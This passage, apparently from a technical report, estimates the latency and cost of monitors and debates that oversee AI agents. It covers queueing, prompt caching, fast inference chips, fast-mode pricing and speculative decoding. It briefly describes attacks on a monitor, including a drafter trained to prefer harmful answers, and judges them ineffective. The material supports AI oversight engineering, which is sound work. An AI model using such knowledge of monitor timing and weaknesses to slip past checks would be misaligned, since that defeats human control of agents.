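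Amdahl's law gives an upper bound on speedup, and real systems tend to fall short of it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested the original version of the law by adding models, rather than processors, to the same task. Even on highly parallel tasks, the measured speedups were significantly below the bound.

### Queues and slow calls

The formulas treat *h* as a constant, which is roughly true only on a lightly loaded server. *JS$^2$* (2026), a study of scheduling agents' requests, found that the main bottleneck shifts from decoding to queueing as more requests run at once.

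Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, give a simple formula for the effect. A request takes *C*₁ seconds on an idle server, plus *C*₂ for each request in progress. In a stable system, the number in progress equals the arrival rate *r* times the time each request stays, *L*. So *L* = *C*₁ + *rLC*₂, and solving for *L* gives

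*L* = *C*₁ / (1 − *rC*₂)

The product *rC*₂ measures load. At a load of 50% a request takes twice as long as on an idle server, and at 90% it takes ten times as long. The formula fitted the measured averages well until the server became saturated. It describes the average request, so the slowest 1% will take longer than it predicts.

The rule that parallel calls count once toward delay is less reliable when the calls share a server. Suppose an operator runs monitors on its own server, and one monitor per command uses 15% of the server's capacity. Five monitors per command would use 75%. A check that takes 1 second on an idle server would take 1.2 seconds with one monitor and 4 seconds with five. A large commercial provider spreads requests over many machines, so the operator's five calls should add much less delay there.

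Parallel calls also take different amounts of time, and the step has to wait for the slowest. If the times are independent, the slowest of five calls typically falls at the 87th percentile of single calls, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about one half. Estimates based on the average will therefore be too low. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) makes this mistake for a system in which a language model scores research papers. The median scoring call took 22 seconds, but one in twenty took about 49 or more. Its estimate for processing five papers in parallel is 53 seconds, including 25 for scoring, which is the average for a single call. At least one of the five calls would usually take longer than that.

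### When reading takes most of the time

If a monitor reads a 100,000-token transcript and answers with a single token, the check is finished when that token arrives. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024) reports that, for a prompt of this length on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model long since superseded, caching cut the time to the first token from 11.5 seconds to 2.4 and the cost by 90%. Caching therefore saves 9.1 seconds per check, whereas raising output speed from 50 to 3,400 tokens a second would save less than 0.02 seconds.

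Newer measurements show the same pattern, but with smaller time savings. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a 50,000-token prompt. Caching cut GPT-4o's time to first token from 4.3 to 1.7 seconds and GPT-5.2's cost from $0.253 to $0.029. In the main experiment, with 10,000-token prompts, the best caching setting for each of four models saved 41% to 80% of the cost but only 6% to 31% of the time to first token. Caching the full context, including tool results, made GPT-4o about 9% slower. Operators can therefore expect caching to save money, but should measure whether it also saves time.

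A prefill speed measured on short prompts will underestimate how long the check takes on long ones, because part of prefill time grows with the square of prompt length and eventually dominates. Ding, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Observation, Not Prediction* once prompts reached tens of thousands of tokens. They also found that the time to first token was nearly constant after a cache hit.

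Once caching shortens prefill, other steps take up a larger share of the wait, much as they did at OpenAI when decoding became fast. The usual serving software has to split the whole text into tokens before it can look anything up in the cache. Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues (2026) found in *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* that, for a 130,000-token prompt on a small model, tokenization took 2% of the time to first token without a cached prefix and 67% with one.

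Reading also accounts for most of the cost. In the TraceLab logs, 59.5% of the estimated cost went on rereading cached context and only 11.2% on output. The median step had about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens, and cost 7 cents. At the prices Zhu and colleagues list, having a monitor on Claude Haiku 4.5 check such a step with a one-token verdict would cost about 1.3 cents if the earlier transcript is in the monitor's own cache, and 12 cents if it isn't. Monitoring would therefore add about a fifth to the agent's cost with caching and more than double it without.

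Cache entries expire, sometimes after only five minutes. A monitor that checks every command will usually find the transcript still cached. An expensive monitor that runs only on rare suspicious commands often won't, so its estimate should use the uncached time and price.

### Checking the estimate against a real system

Before relying on these numbers, the operator should run the scheme on a sample of real traffic. For each call, the operator should log the times of the request, the first token and the last token, and separate counts of fresh input, cached input, reasoning and answer tokens. Plotting duration against output tokens, for calls with inputs of similar length, gives the two most important quantities. The slope of the line is the time per output token, or 1/*s*, and its intercept on the vertical axis is the overhead plus prefill time.

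Verma recommends recording the median, 95th and 99th percentile latencies, along with the rates at which requests arrive and the server completes them. An overload may not show up in latency alone. In one of Verma's tests, a server received 64 requests a second and completed only 31, yet its median time to first token was 84 milliseconds, compared with 67 under light load.

The way in which an estimate is wrong usually points to the cause.

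| What the operator sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every call is too slow by about the same amount | The overhead is higher than assumed |
| The error grows with the length of the output | The output speed is lower than assumed, or the estimate left out reasoning tokens |
| The error grows with the length of the transcript | Cache misses, or a prefill speed measured on shorter inputs |
| The error appears only at busy times | Queueing |
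| Single calls match the estimate but the ensemble is slow | The estimate used the average call and not the slowest, or the members compete for the same machine |
| The time is right but the bill is too high | Retries, cache misses, or parallel calls that keep running after the verdict is settled |

Operators who rent a chip by the hour have to work out their cost per token by dividing the rent by the throughput, which depends heavily on how full the batches are. For a chip rented at $4 an hour, Verma calculated that a small model cost $7.96 per million output tokens when it handled one request at a time, and about $0.06 when it worked through a large batch continuously. The cost of a monitor that sits idle between commands will be closer to the higher figure.

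## What specialized chips deliver and what the speed costs

The speeds in these estimates range from 50 to 3,400 tokens a second. Most of that variation comes from where a chip stores the model's weights and how many users it serves each time it reads them.

### Why memory limits output speed

A chip rereads weights for every token it generates, so output speed can't exceed the memory's bandwidth (the data it delivers per second) divided by the data each token requires. Many large models route each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and only the weights used for that token count toward the limit.

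Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, work out the limit for GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters. Stored at four bits per parameter, its active weights take up about 21 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 graphics processors (GPUs) can read 64,000 gigabytes a second from memory. The most a single user could get is therefore

64,000 / 21 ≈ 3,047 tokens a second

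before any use of speculative decoding. Real servers don't come close. The best speed Shan and colleagues report on this hardware is 494 tokens a second, with software that serves one request at a time. It stored the weights at eight bits, which halves the limit to about 1,520. Conventional software reached 256 at most, even on newer or larger GPU systems.

Delays between operations take up the rest of the time. Conventional software runs the model as thousands of small GPU programs, and starting and finishing each one takes time. Memory bandwidth per GPU grows two- to threefold with each generation, but the delay before memory responds hasn't improved.

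GPUs keep the weights in memory chips beside the processor. The chipmakers Cerebras and Groq keep them in SRAM, a faster type of memory built into the processor itself. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) gives the memory bandwidth of the company's current chip as 21 million gigabytes a second, more than 300 times that of the eight-GPU server.

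If one wafer held all of GLM-5's active weights, the wafer could read them a million times a second, but Cerebras systems produce only up to a few thousand tokens a second. Memory bandwidth has practically stopped limiting the speed of these chips.

### What on-chip memory gives up

SRAM needs much more silicon per bit than DRAM. A Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM and one of Nvidia's Groq chips holds only half a gigabyte, while a current Nvidia GPU has 288 gigabytes of DRAM next to the processor. A full rack of 256 Groq chips holds 128 gigabytes. That is enough for a model with 31 billion parameters at 16 bits each, but GLM-5 would need 372 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter.

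A large model has to be split across several wafers. Cerebras used four for Llama 3 70B, with some of the model's layers on each, so every token passes through all four in turn. The connection between wafers is slow, at 150 gigabytes a second, and each crossing adds a delay. Keeping every wafer busy takes at least as many simultaneous requests as there are wafers. Each request needs its own key-value cache, which has to fit alongside the weights in each wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory.

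Fewer users can therefore share the machine. For DeepSeek V4, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, Xie and colleagues compare 24 Cerebras systems with five Nvidia racks that would cost the same. The Cerebras systems hold about one terabyte of memory in total, and the racks hold about 100. After loading the weights, each rack has over 19 terabytes left for users' caches.

The shortage of memory also limits how much a monitor can read. In May 2026, Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens per request. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found that almost half were longer than that. A monitor on such a service couldn't read those transcripts in full, so the operator would have to cut them, which might remove the earlier step that makes a command suspicious.

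These limits will probably last for some years. The memory on Cerebras's wafer grew from 40 to 44 gigabytes between its second and third generations, and the next system will use the same wafer at a higher clock speed. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking as manufacturing improves, so adding memory would leave less room for arithmetic circuits. Cerebras is exploring a second wafer of memory bonded to the first, but Xie and colleagues doubt it will be ready soon.

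On-chip memory does little to speed up prefill (processing the input), which depends mainly on arithmetic speed. A whole Cerebras wafer performs about 15.6 quadrillion operations a second, roughly as many as one current Nvidia GPU working at lower precision. Nvidia sells its Groq racks as an addition to its GPU systems, with the GPUs handling prefill and the Groq chips speeding up decode.

### Speeds on offer in late 2026

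The highest speed is 3,400 tokens a second, for Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, with a 100,000-token context. Artificial Analysis measured it, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*. Groq 3 LPX is Nvidia's rack of Groq chips, based on technology that Nvidia licensed for $20 billion in December 2025.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a large model, ran at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes this as up to 14 times the speed of Standard, the company's ordinary service, which implies that Standard runs at about 54 tokens a second.

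Ultrafast inference doesn't always require specialized chips. OpenAI runs the Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, on Nvidia's ordinary Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that it runs at up to eight times the speed of the Standard version, which would be up to 320 tokens a second if Standard ran at 40.

OpenAI and Anthropic also sell fast modes with smaller gains. Anthropic advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a standard speed of 52.8 tokens a second for the earlier Opus 5, so its fast mode would reach about 130.

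| Model and service | Output speed, tokens/s | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,400 | Artificial Analysis, August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 8 times Standard | Harris for Nvidia, October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | Calculated from *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |

Sellers quote maximum speeds, and users may get less. Claude Opus 4.6's fast mode originally delivered more than 100 tokens a second, compared with 40 at standard speed. By May 2026 that had fallen to about 70, according to data that Xie and colleagues gathered with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Vercel, which runs a similar service, measured a median of 84 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra's Fast mode, after a wait of 1.1 seconds for the first token. That wait alone would use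 up the time available for a blocking check in chat.

Completing a task speeds up less than generating tokens does. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that Ultrafast completed GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional tasks, 5.6 times faster than Standard. Er writes for Cerebras, which ran the test. If token generation became 14 times faster and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law implies that it took up 88% of the original time. The other 12% would then make up about two thirds of Ultrafast's total time, so a still faster chip could cut that total by at most about a third.

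### Why fast tokens cost more

Smaller batches speed up each user's tokens but leave the operator with fewer tokens to sell in total. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues measured, raising the speed per user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens a second, cut throughput per GPU to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

At a rent of $4 an hour, the slow setting would cost $0.19 per million tokens and the fast one $5.56. A seller can offer either with the same model on the same chip. Buyers therefore mostly have to choose between cheap inference and fast inference.

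Better hardware improves both speed and throughput. Xie and colleagues found that Nvidia's GB300 rack produced 20 times as many tokens per GPU as the older H100 at 40 tokens a second per user, and 100 times as many at 120 tokens a second. On-chip memory also lets a machine serve more users at speeds that are hard to reach with GPUs. But an operator who doesn't need the speed can still save money by using larger batches.

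The sellers' price lists show the same choice. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives GPT-6 Astra's Standard price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Ultrafast costs $60 and $300, six times as much for up to eight times the speed. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 and $10 at Standard, one fifth of Astra's price, and $12 and $60 at Ultrafast, 20% more than Astra at Standard.

For the newer GPT-6.2 models, Ultrafast costs three times the Standard price until 28 February 2027 and six times after that. An operator who budgets for monitoring at the current price should expect the Ultrafast portion to double.

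The premium for fast modes has fallen quickly. Opus 4.6's fast mode cost six times the standard price for an advertised speedup of up to 2.5 times. Appwrite, a software company, gives GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard price as $5 and $30, and OpenAI's *Prioritetsbearbetning för API-kunder* lists the model's Fast mode at $10 and $60, twice as much for the same advertised speedup. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a later price of $8 and $40. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists fast mode at twice the standard price, $16 and $80 compared with $8 and $40.

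Using a much smaller model saves far more money than using a slower service. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, one hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's prices.

The table below applies these prices to two schemes from the earlier worked example: a monitor that writes a 200-token verdict, and a three-round debate in which the debaters take turns. Neither uses caching or reasoning tokens.

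| Model and service | 1,000 checks by one monitor | 1,000 debates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Standard | $0.30 | $3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Standard | $6 | $64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | $36 | $382 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | $30 | $318 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | $180 | $1,908 |

A thousand debates on Sol at Standard cost about a third as much as a thousand single checks on Astra at Ultrafast. Delayed checks can use OpenAI's batch service, which costs half the Standard price. The same Astra tokens cost 12 times as much at Ultrafast as in a batch.

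Ultrafast input also costs six times as much, although the advertised speedup is in generating output. This makes Ultrafast a poor choice for a monitor that reads a lot and writes little. If Astra is the monitor and gives a one-token verdict, checking the median coding-agent step in the TraceLab logs costs about 13 cents at Standard and more than 75 cents at Ultrafast, even with the earlier transcript cached.

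### A fast monitor for a slower model

A monitor can run on different hardware from the model it watches. A small monitor on a fast chip can check a large model running on an ordinary GPU, so the operator pays for fast inference only on the monitor's tokens.

Suppose an agent generates 54 tokens a second and writes 214 tokens per step, the median in the TraceLab logs. The monitor writes a 200-token verdict, and each call adds 0.3 seconds of overhead. Ignoring prefill and tool time, the delays are as follows.

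| Agent's speed | Monitor's speed | Agent's call | Check | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens/s | 54 tokens/s | 4.3 s | 4.0 s | 94% |
| 54 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s | 4.3 s | 0.57 s | 13% |
| 54 tokens/s | 3,400 tokens/s | 4.3 s | 0.36 s | 8% |
| 750 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s | 0.59 s | 0.57 s | 97% |
| 750 tokens/s | 3,400 tokens/s | 0.59 s | 0.36 s | 61% |
| 750 tokens/s | 54 tokens/s | 0.59 s | 4.0 s | 684% |

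A monitor running at 3,400 tokens a second keeps the delay under the 10% limit suggested earlier for agents. It can write 63 tokens for each one the agent writes, so it has time to reason, but with 500 reasoning tokens before the verdict, the check would take about half a second and add a 12% delay. Faster chips also don't ensure that a model with 31 billion parameters catches enough of what a much larger agent does wrong.

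A fast monitor does not have to be tiny or cost more per token than the agent it checks. Until the end of February, GPT-6.2 Sol at Ultrafast costs $6 and $30, while GPT-6.2 Astra at Standard costs $8 and $40. An operator can therefore use Sol to check Astra's commands quickly at a lower price per token. From March, Sol at Ultrafast will cost $12 and $60 and will no longer be cheaper.

If the agent and the monitor speed up equally, the relative delay doesn't shrink. Moving both from 54 to 750 tokens a second shortens the check from 4.0 seconds to 0.57, but the agent's call shortens almost as much. The check therefore still nearly doubles the time per step, and the operator gets only about half the speed the chip could deliver. Even a monitor running at 3,400 tokens a second adds 61% to the time per step, because its overhead is longer than the time the faster agent spends writing.

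This argument is weaker when something other than the model takes up time. If each step includes five seconds of tool use, a monitor running at the agent's speed adds 43% to the step's duration when both run at 54 tokens a second, but only 10% when both run at 750. The argument also matters less in chat and voice, where the limit is how long people will wait, which doesn't change as models get faster. Cutting a check from four seconds to half a second may make it acceptable there instead of unusable.

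Faster agents also put more pressure on the people who review alarms, because those people work no faster than before. If an agent finishes its work 5.6 times faster and immediately starts more, a monitor with the same false positive rate raises 5.6 times as many false alarms per hour.

### Limits on access and supply

An operator can use these speeds only if the provider has capacity to sell. OpenAI opened Ultrafast for GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers and said access would grow with capacity. OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing through 2028. To deliver that, Cerebras must ship about ten times as many servers as it has shipped to date, according to Xie and colleagues. Nvidia's Groq racks entered full production only in August 2026, and the cloud company Nebius was the first customer to commit.

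A fast service is easier to expand on GPUs than on specialized chips, because a provider can move GPUs between fast and ordinary work from hour to hour, whereas its number of specialized chips is fixed once it has bought them. OpenAI has widened access to its newer Ultrafast services. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers on the company's $200 plan can now use Ultrafast with GPT-6.2 Sol. For use in products, however, OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* describes API requests only for organizations that have Ultrafast access.

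The choice of models is also narrow, and often excludes the ones an operator would want as monitors. OpenAI lists Ultrafast prices for Astra and Sol but not for the cheaper Luna, and Anthropic doesn't offer fast mode for its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. An open model on a specialized chip may be a better option for monitoring. The largest model in regular production on Cerebras's public cloud in May had 120 billion parameters, which is restrictive for agents but much less so for monitors.

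Requests to a fast mode can also fall back to ordinary speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode* says this may happen when a customer sends at least a million tokens a minute and increases that rate by more than 50% within 15 minutes. An operator who switches on a monitor for all traffic at once could easily meet both conditions. OpenAI charges the Standard price for such requests and marks them in the response, so the operator doesn't overpay but may miss the latency budget.

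In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requests also drop to standard speed when they reach a separate limit for fast mode. The two speeds use separate caches, so when a request changes speed, the model may have to process the transcript again as well as write more slowly. If a monitor's transcript is long, processing it again could take longer than writing the verdict at standard speed.

OpenAI's speed guarantees don't cover the slowest requests. OpenAI promises enterprise customers more than 80 tokens a second in GPT-5.6 Sol's Fast mode 99% of the time. But the promise applies to the median request in each five-minute period, so up to half of the requests could be slower without breaking it. GPT-6 Astra's Fast mode has no latency guarantee.

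Fast modes can be withdrawn at short notice. Anthropic deprecated fast mode for Claude Opus 4.7 on 25 June 2026 and removed it on 24 July. It also gave about a month's notice for Opus 4.8's fast mode, with removal on 30 November. An operator who depends on a fast monitor needs either a replacement that has already been through the same tests or enough room in the latency budget to run the existing monitor at standard speed.

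## When speculative decoding helps

Operators can also use speculative decoding to speed up a model on the chips they already have. It produces several tokens each time the model reads its weights, while ordinary decoding produces one. In theory this doesn't change what the model writes, so a monitor gets faster without becoming less accurate. The speedup depends mostly on how much the monitor writes and how busy its server is.

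### The algorithm

A language model has to write its tokens one at a time, but if something else proposes the next few, the model can check them all in a single pass, much as it reads its input during prefill. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, turned this into an algorithm that repeats four steps:

1. A drafter, much faster than the main model, writes *k* tokens one after another.
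2. The main model processes all *k* tokens in one pass and computes how likely it would have been to write each of them.
3. Working from left to right, the algorithm accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* is the main model's probability for that token and *q* is the drafter's.
4. At the first rejection, the algorithm discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that the main model rates higher than the drafter does, in proportion to *p* − *q*. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the main model.

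Every pass produces at least one token, so even a useless drafter can't increase the number of passes the main model makes.

The drafter may be a small model from the same family or an add-on such as EAGLE, an extra layer that predicts tokens from the main model's internal states. The simplest method, n-gram drafting, needs no draft model. It looks for an earlier place in the text where the last few tokens occurred and copies what followed.

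### Why the verdicts don't change

Suppose a monitor is about to write either "flag" or "allow". The main model gives "flag" a probability of 30%, but the drafter gives it 10%.

The drafter proposes "flag" 10% of the time, and the algorithm always accepts it, because *p* is larger than *q*. It proposes "allow" 90% of the time, and the algorithm accepts that with probability 0.7/0.9, which gives "allow" in 70% of all cases. In the remaining 20%, the algorithm rejects "allow" and writes "flag" instead, because "flag" is the only token with a higher probability under the main model than under the drafter. The monitor therefore writes "flag" 30% of the time, exactly as it would have without the drafter.

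This works for any number of possible tokens. The chance that the drafter proposes a token and the algorithm keeps it is *q* × min(1, *p*/*q*), which is the smaller of *p* and *q*. When that is less than *p*, the replacement step adds exactly the difference. A poor drafter causes more rejections, which slows generation but doesn't affect accuracy.

Real systems don't match the theory perfectly, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, compared outputs generated with and without speculation in 2,859 pairs, where the models always chose the most likely token. The two outputs were identical in about 91% of pairs, and the difference changed how an automatic classifier scored the output for safety in only 10 pairs (0.35%). Kadadekar also trained a drafter to prefer harmful answers. Across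 4,006 samples, the main model's output was the same as with an ordinary drafter.

These were small models answering test questions, and Kadadekar didn't test EAGLE or random sampling. The result is still reassuring for monitors, since compromising the drafter would be an obvious way to attack a monitor.

The guarantee covers only the exact acceptance rule. Some faster variants, which *SelfJudge* (2025) describes as judge decoding, use a trained classifier to accept tokens that the main model might not have written. (This "judge" is unrelated to the judge in a debate.) An operator who uses such a variant should remeasure the monitor's error rates.

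### From tokens per pass to speedup

Let *a* be the acceptance rate, the chance that the algorithm accepts a drafted token once it has accepted those before it. In the example above it was 80%. Each pass produces one token for certain, a second with probability *a*, a third with probability *a*², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k* = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

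With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this comes to about 3.4 tokens. Each additional draft token adds less than the one before, and at this acceptance rate no draft length can yield more than five.

The speedup is smaller than 3.4 because drafting takes time too. If the drafter needs a fraction *c* of the main model's time per pass, a round takes 1 + *kc* times as long as an ordinary decoding step, and the speedup is

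(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / ((1 − *a*)(1 + *kc*))

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, report a *c* of about 12.5% for a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter drafter, which would give a speedup of 2.2 with *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4. For an 8-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter, they estimate a *c* of 37.5%, which would reduce the speedup to 1.3 at the same *a* and *k*. In their tests on school-level math, the smaller model accepted more of its drafts than the larger one (81% against 75%) but sped up much less. Monitors are often small models, so a separate drafter may not be worth running for them, though EAGLE's drafting takes less time.

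The formula also assumes that every drafted token has the same chance of acceptance. Liu and colleagues found that GLM-4.5-Air's built-in drafter had 92% of its first tokens accepted but only 38% of its third tokens.

### What happens on a busy server

The formula also assumes that checking five tokens takes no longer than producing one. This is roughly true on a lightly loaded server, where the arithmetic units are mostly idle. With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, the main model processes five positions to get 3.4 tokens, which is about 50% more arithmetic per token than ordinary decoding. But in a large batch the arithmetic units are already busy, so the extra work takes extra time.

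In tests that Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, EAGLE made Llama 3.1 8B 1.73 times faster with one request at a time but only 1.21 times faster with 128. Drafting a branching tree of possible continuations, instead of a single sequence, lost its advantage sooner. A tree of 21 tokens was the fastest option the team tried for single requests, but with 64 requests at a time it was slower than plain decoding on every workload.

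Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *JS²* that speculation slowed down every system they tested once batches were large enough. The break-even point is the largest batch at which speculation still helps.

| Model | Hardware | Break-even batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Four RTX 4090s | 28 |
| Qwen3-14B | Two RTX 4090s | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | Two A100s | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | One A100 | 52 |
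| Llama 3.3 70B | Four A100s | 64 |

These results are less favorable than Liu and colleagues', probably because the models were larger and the GPUs older or weaker. Verma still measured gains of 13% to 23% at a batch size of 64, using a newer version of EAGLE with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. An operator can't safely assume that their system will have the same break-even point as someone else's.

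Batch size depends on the traffic, so an operator can't simply choose it. Kong and colleagues' latency model, published in May 2026, infers batch size from the request rate. A server that receives 5 requests a second and spends 2 seconds on each has an average of 10 in progress. As in the earlier discussion of queues, *C*₁ is a request's time on an idle server and *C*₂ is the extra time for each request in progress.

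Speculation changes both constants. It always reduced *C*₁ in their tests, because the main model makes fewer passes. But it usually increased *C*₂, except at very high acceptance rates. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the factors by which speculation multiplies *C*₁ and *C*₂, and *u* is the load without speculation (the request rate times *C*₂), then

speedup = (1/*R*₁) × (1 + (1 − *R*₂) × *u*/(1 − *u*))

If speculation halves *C*₁ and raises *C*₂ by 20%, the speedup is 2 on an idle server and 1.6 at 50% load, and it disappears at about 71% load. At 80% load, requests take two and a half times as long as they would without speculation. An operator who tested the monitor only on an idle server would see its speed double, but the monitor would then miss its latency budget at the busiest time of day.

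The best draft length also depends on load. Long drafts reduce *C*₁ further but tend to increase *C*₂, so they suit lightly loaded servers. Kong and colleagues suggest that a server could measure its acceptance and request rates and keep adjusting the draft length to minimize predicted latency.

### Drafting while the main model checks

In ordinary speculative decoding, the drafter waits for the main model to finish checking one draft before starting the next. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding*, Kumar, Dao and May (2026) removed most of this wait. While the main model checks a draft, the drafter predicts how many tokens the model will accept and which token it will add, then prepares a draft for each likely outcome. If one of these predictions is right, the next draft is ready immediately.

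Their system was almost five times faster than plain decoding on average, and 30% faster than the best speculative systems they compared it with. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on four H100 GPUs and the drafter on a fifth, and sent one request at a time from four sets of math, coding and chat tasks. The model always chose the most likely token.

A single debate on a dedicated machine would come close to these conditions, but a monitor that checks all of a company's traffic wouldn't. In a batch, one wrong guess makes every request wait for a new draft. If each guess had a 90% chance of being right, a batch of 16 requests would avoid the wait only 19% of the time. For large batches, Kumar and colleagues switch to a faster, cruder fallback drafter and still report a 20% advantage over ordinary speculation. They also say that speculation generally doesn't help work where only throughput matters, which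 includes most delayed checks.

### Which oversight calls benefit

The table below applies Liu and colleagues' two speedups to the earlier worked example, with 0.3 seconds of overhead per call and plain decoding at 50 tokens a second. Plain decoding would probably be slower on a busy server, but keeping its speed fixed isolates the effect of speculation.

| Check | Output tokens | Plain decoding | 1.73 times faster (batch of 1) | 1.21 times faster (batch of 128) |
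|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token verdict | 1 | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Monitor with a reasoned verdict | 200 | 4.3 s | 2.6 s | 3.6 s |
| Debate, taking turns | 2,300 | 48 s | 29 s | 40 s |
| Debate with reasoning tokens | 16,300 | 328 s | 191 s | 272 s |

Speculative decoding doesn't speed up a one-token verdict, because the main model has to make one pass anyway. If the monitor spends most of its time reading, a separate drafter may slow it down, since the drafter has to read the transcript too. The drafter also needs its own key-value cache. Liu and colleagues paired an 8-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter. With that pair, the cache for a 30,000-token transcript would take up 7.9 gigabytes instead of 4.4. The newer version of EAGLE adds only about 3% to the cache.

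Speculative decoding cuts the time for both checks by about 40%, saving 19 seconds on the debate and 1.7 seconds on the reasoned verdict. Both still take much longer than the one-second budget for chat. Speculative decoding can bring a blocking check within its budget if it narrowly misses without it, but a 29-second debate is still useful only where the operator could already wait most of a minute.

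Reasoning tokens seem no harder to draft than ordinary text. The newer version of EAGLE made a reasoning model 1.64 to 1.80 times faster on difficult math and science questions. Drafting tended to work better as the reasoning grew longer and more repetitive.

Speculative decoding helps least with the monitors that operators use most, because those monitors screen all traffic and so process requests in large batches. A compute-heavy check that runs only on rare suspicious items can gain much more if it doesn't share its server with busier work. Ensembles gain even less if all their members run on one machine. If five monitors checked every item, the server with 10 requests in progress would have at least 50, which is past the break-even point for three of the five systems Wen and colleagues tested.

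### Are verdicts easier to draft?

Speculative decoding should work well for monitors. Their verdicts often follow a template, with the same field names and stock phrases each time, and a drafter should learn these easily. Wen and colleagues list tool calls and responses with a fixed structure as good opportunities for speculation. Monitors that quote evidence also copy text from the transcript, which suits n-gram drafting. Liu and colleagues found that n-gram drafting achieved up to twice EAGLE's speedup on code-editing tasks where the output repeated much of the prompt.

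The draft model may well predict the decisive word wrong, particularly on difficult cases. This has little effect on speed because it causes only one rejection in a verdict of perhaps 30 tokens.

There seem to be no published acceptance rates for the outputs of judges or classifiers. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, measured acceptance rates for code, math, logic and chat, and found that the type of task predicted them better than a token's position in the draft did. Chat had the highest rate even though its next tokens were the least predictable by the usual measure, so intuition about which text is easy to draft isn't very reliable.

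If templates raised the acceptance rate *a* from 0.8 to 0.95, a pass with *k* = 4 drafted tokens would produce 4.5 tokens instead of 3.4. With a drafter that takes 12.5% of the main model's time, the speedup would be 3.0. A 30-token verdict from a model that normally generates 50 tokens a second would then take 0.5 seconds, including overhead, instead of 0.9 without speculative decoding. That would be a useful gain for a chat product, but nobody has measured the acceptance rate it depends on.

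### Using the drafter as a monitor

Speculative decoding may also reduce the compute some monitors need. *Speculative Probing* (2026) trained small classifiers on the drafting layers that come with many current models. Those layers already process the text during speculation, so the classifiers add little computation. On unsafe prompts in several languages, they matched or beat dedicated safety classifiers with 8 billion parameters. The other tests covered contradictory instructions and certain patterns in a model's reasoning, so they don't show whether the small classifiers could recognize a harmful command from an agent.

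*SafeSpec* (2026) builds a safety check into the drafting loop. When the check detects a problem, the system goes back and generates a safer continuation. On ordinary math and science questions, this happened about once in 25 prompts, and the system kept the full 2.06-fold speedup from speculation. Attacks trigger the check more often and take longer to answer, which seems acceptable.

### When to turn it on

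The provider usually decides whether a model rented through an API uses speculative decoding. The advertised speed may already include the gain, so multiplying that speed by a speedup from a research paper could count the gain twice.

Operators who run their own monitor should turn on speculative decoding if the monitor writes at least a few dozen tokens per check and checks finish sooner with it on at normal peak load. Verma recommends a paired test on the actual system and requires the speedup to exceed 1.0 by more than the measurement error. In one of Verma's own tests, n-gram drafting was less than half as fast as plain decoding for single requests but 30% faster for batches of four.

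If load regularly crosses the break-even point, the server should switch speculation off completely above it, rather than just set the draft length to zero. Wen and colleagues found that a draft length of zero still left an overhead of 14% to 35% in vLLM, a widely used serving program, and 5% to 13% in SGLang, another such program. Their own switch cut the overhead to under 4%.

The test should record four things:

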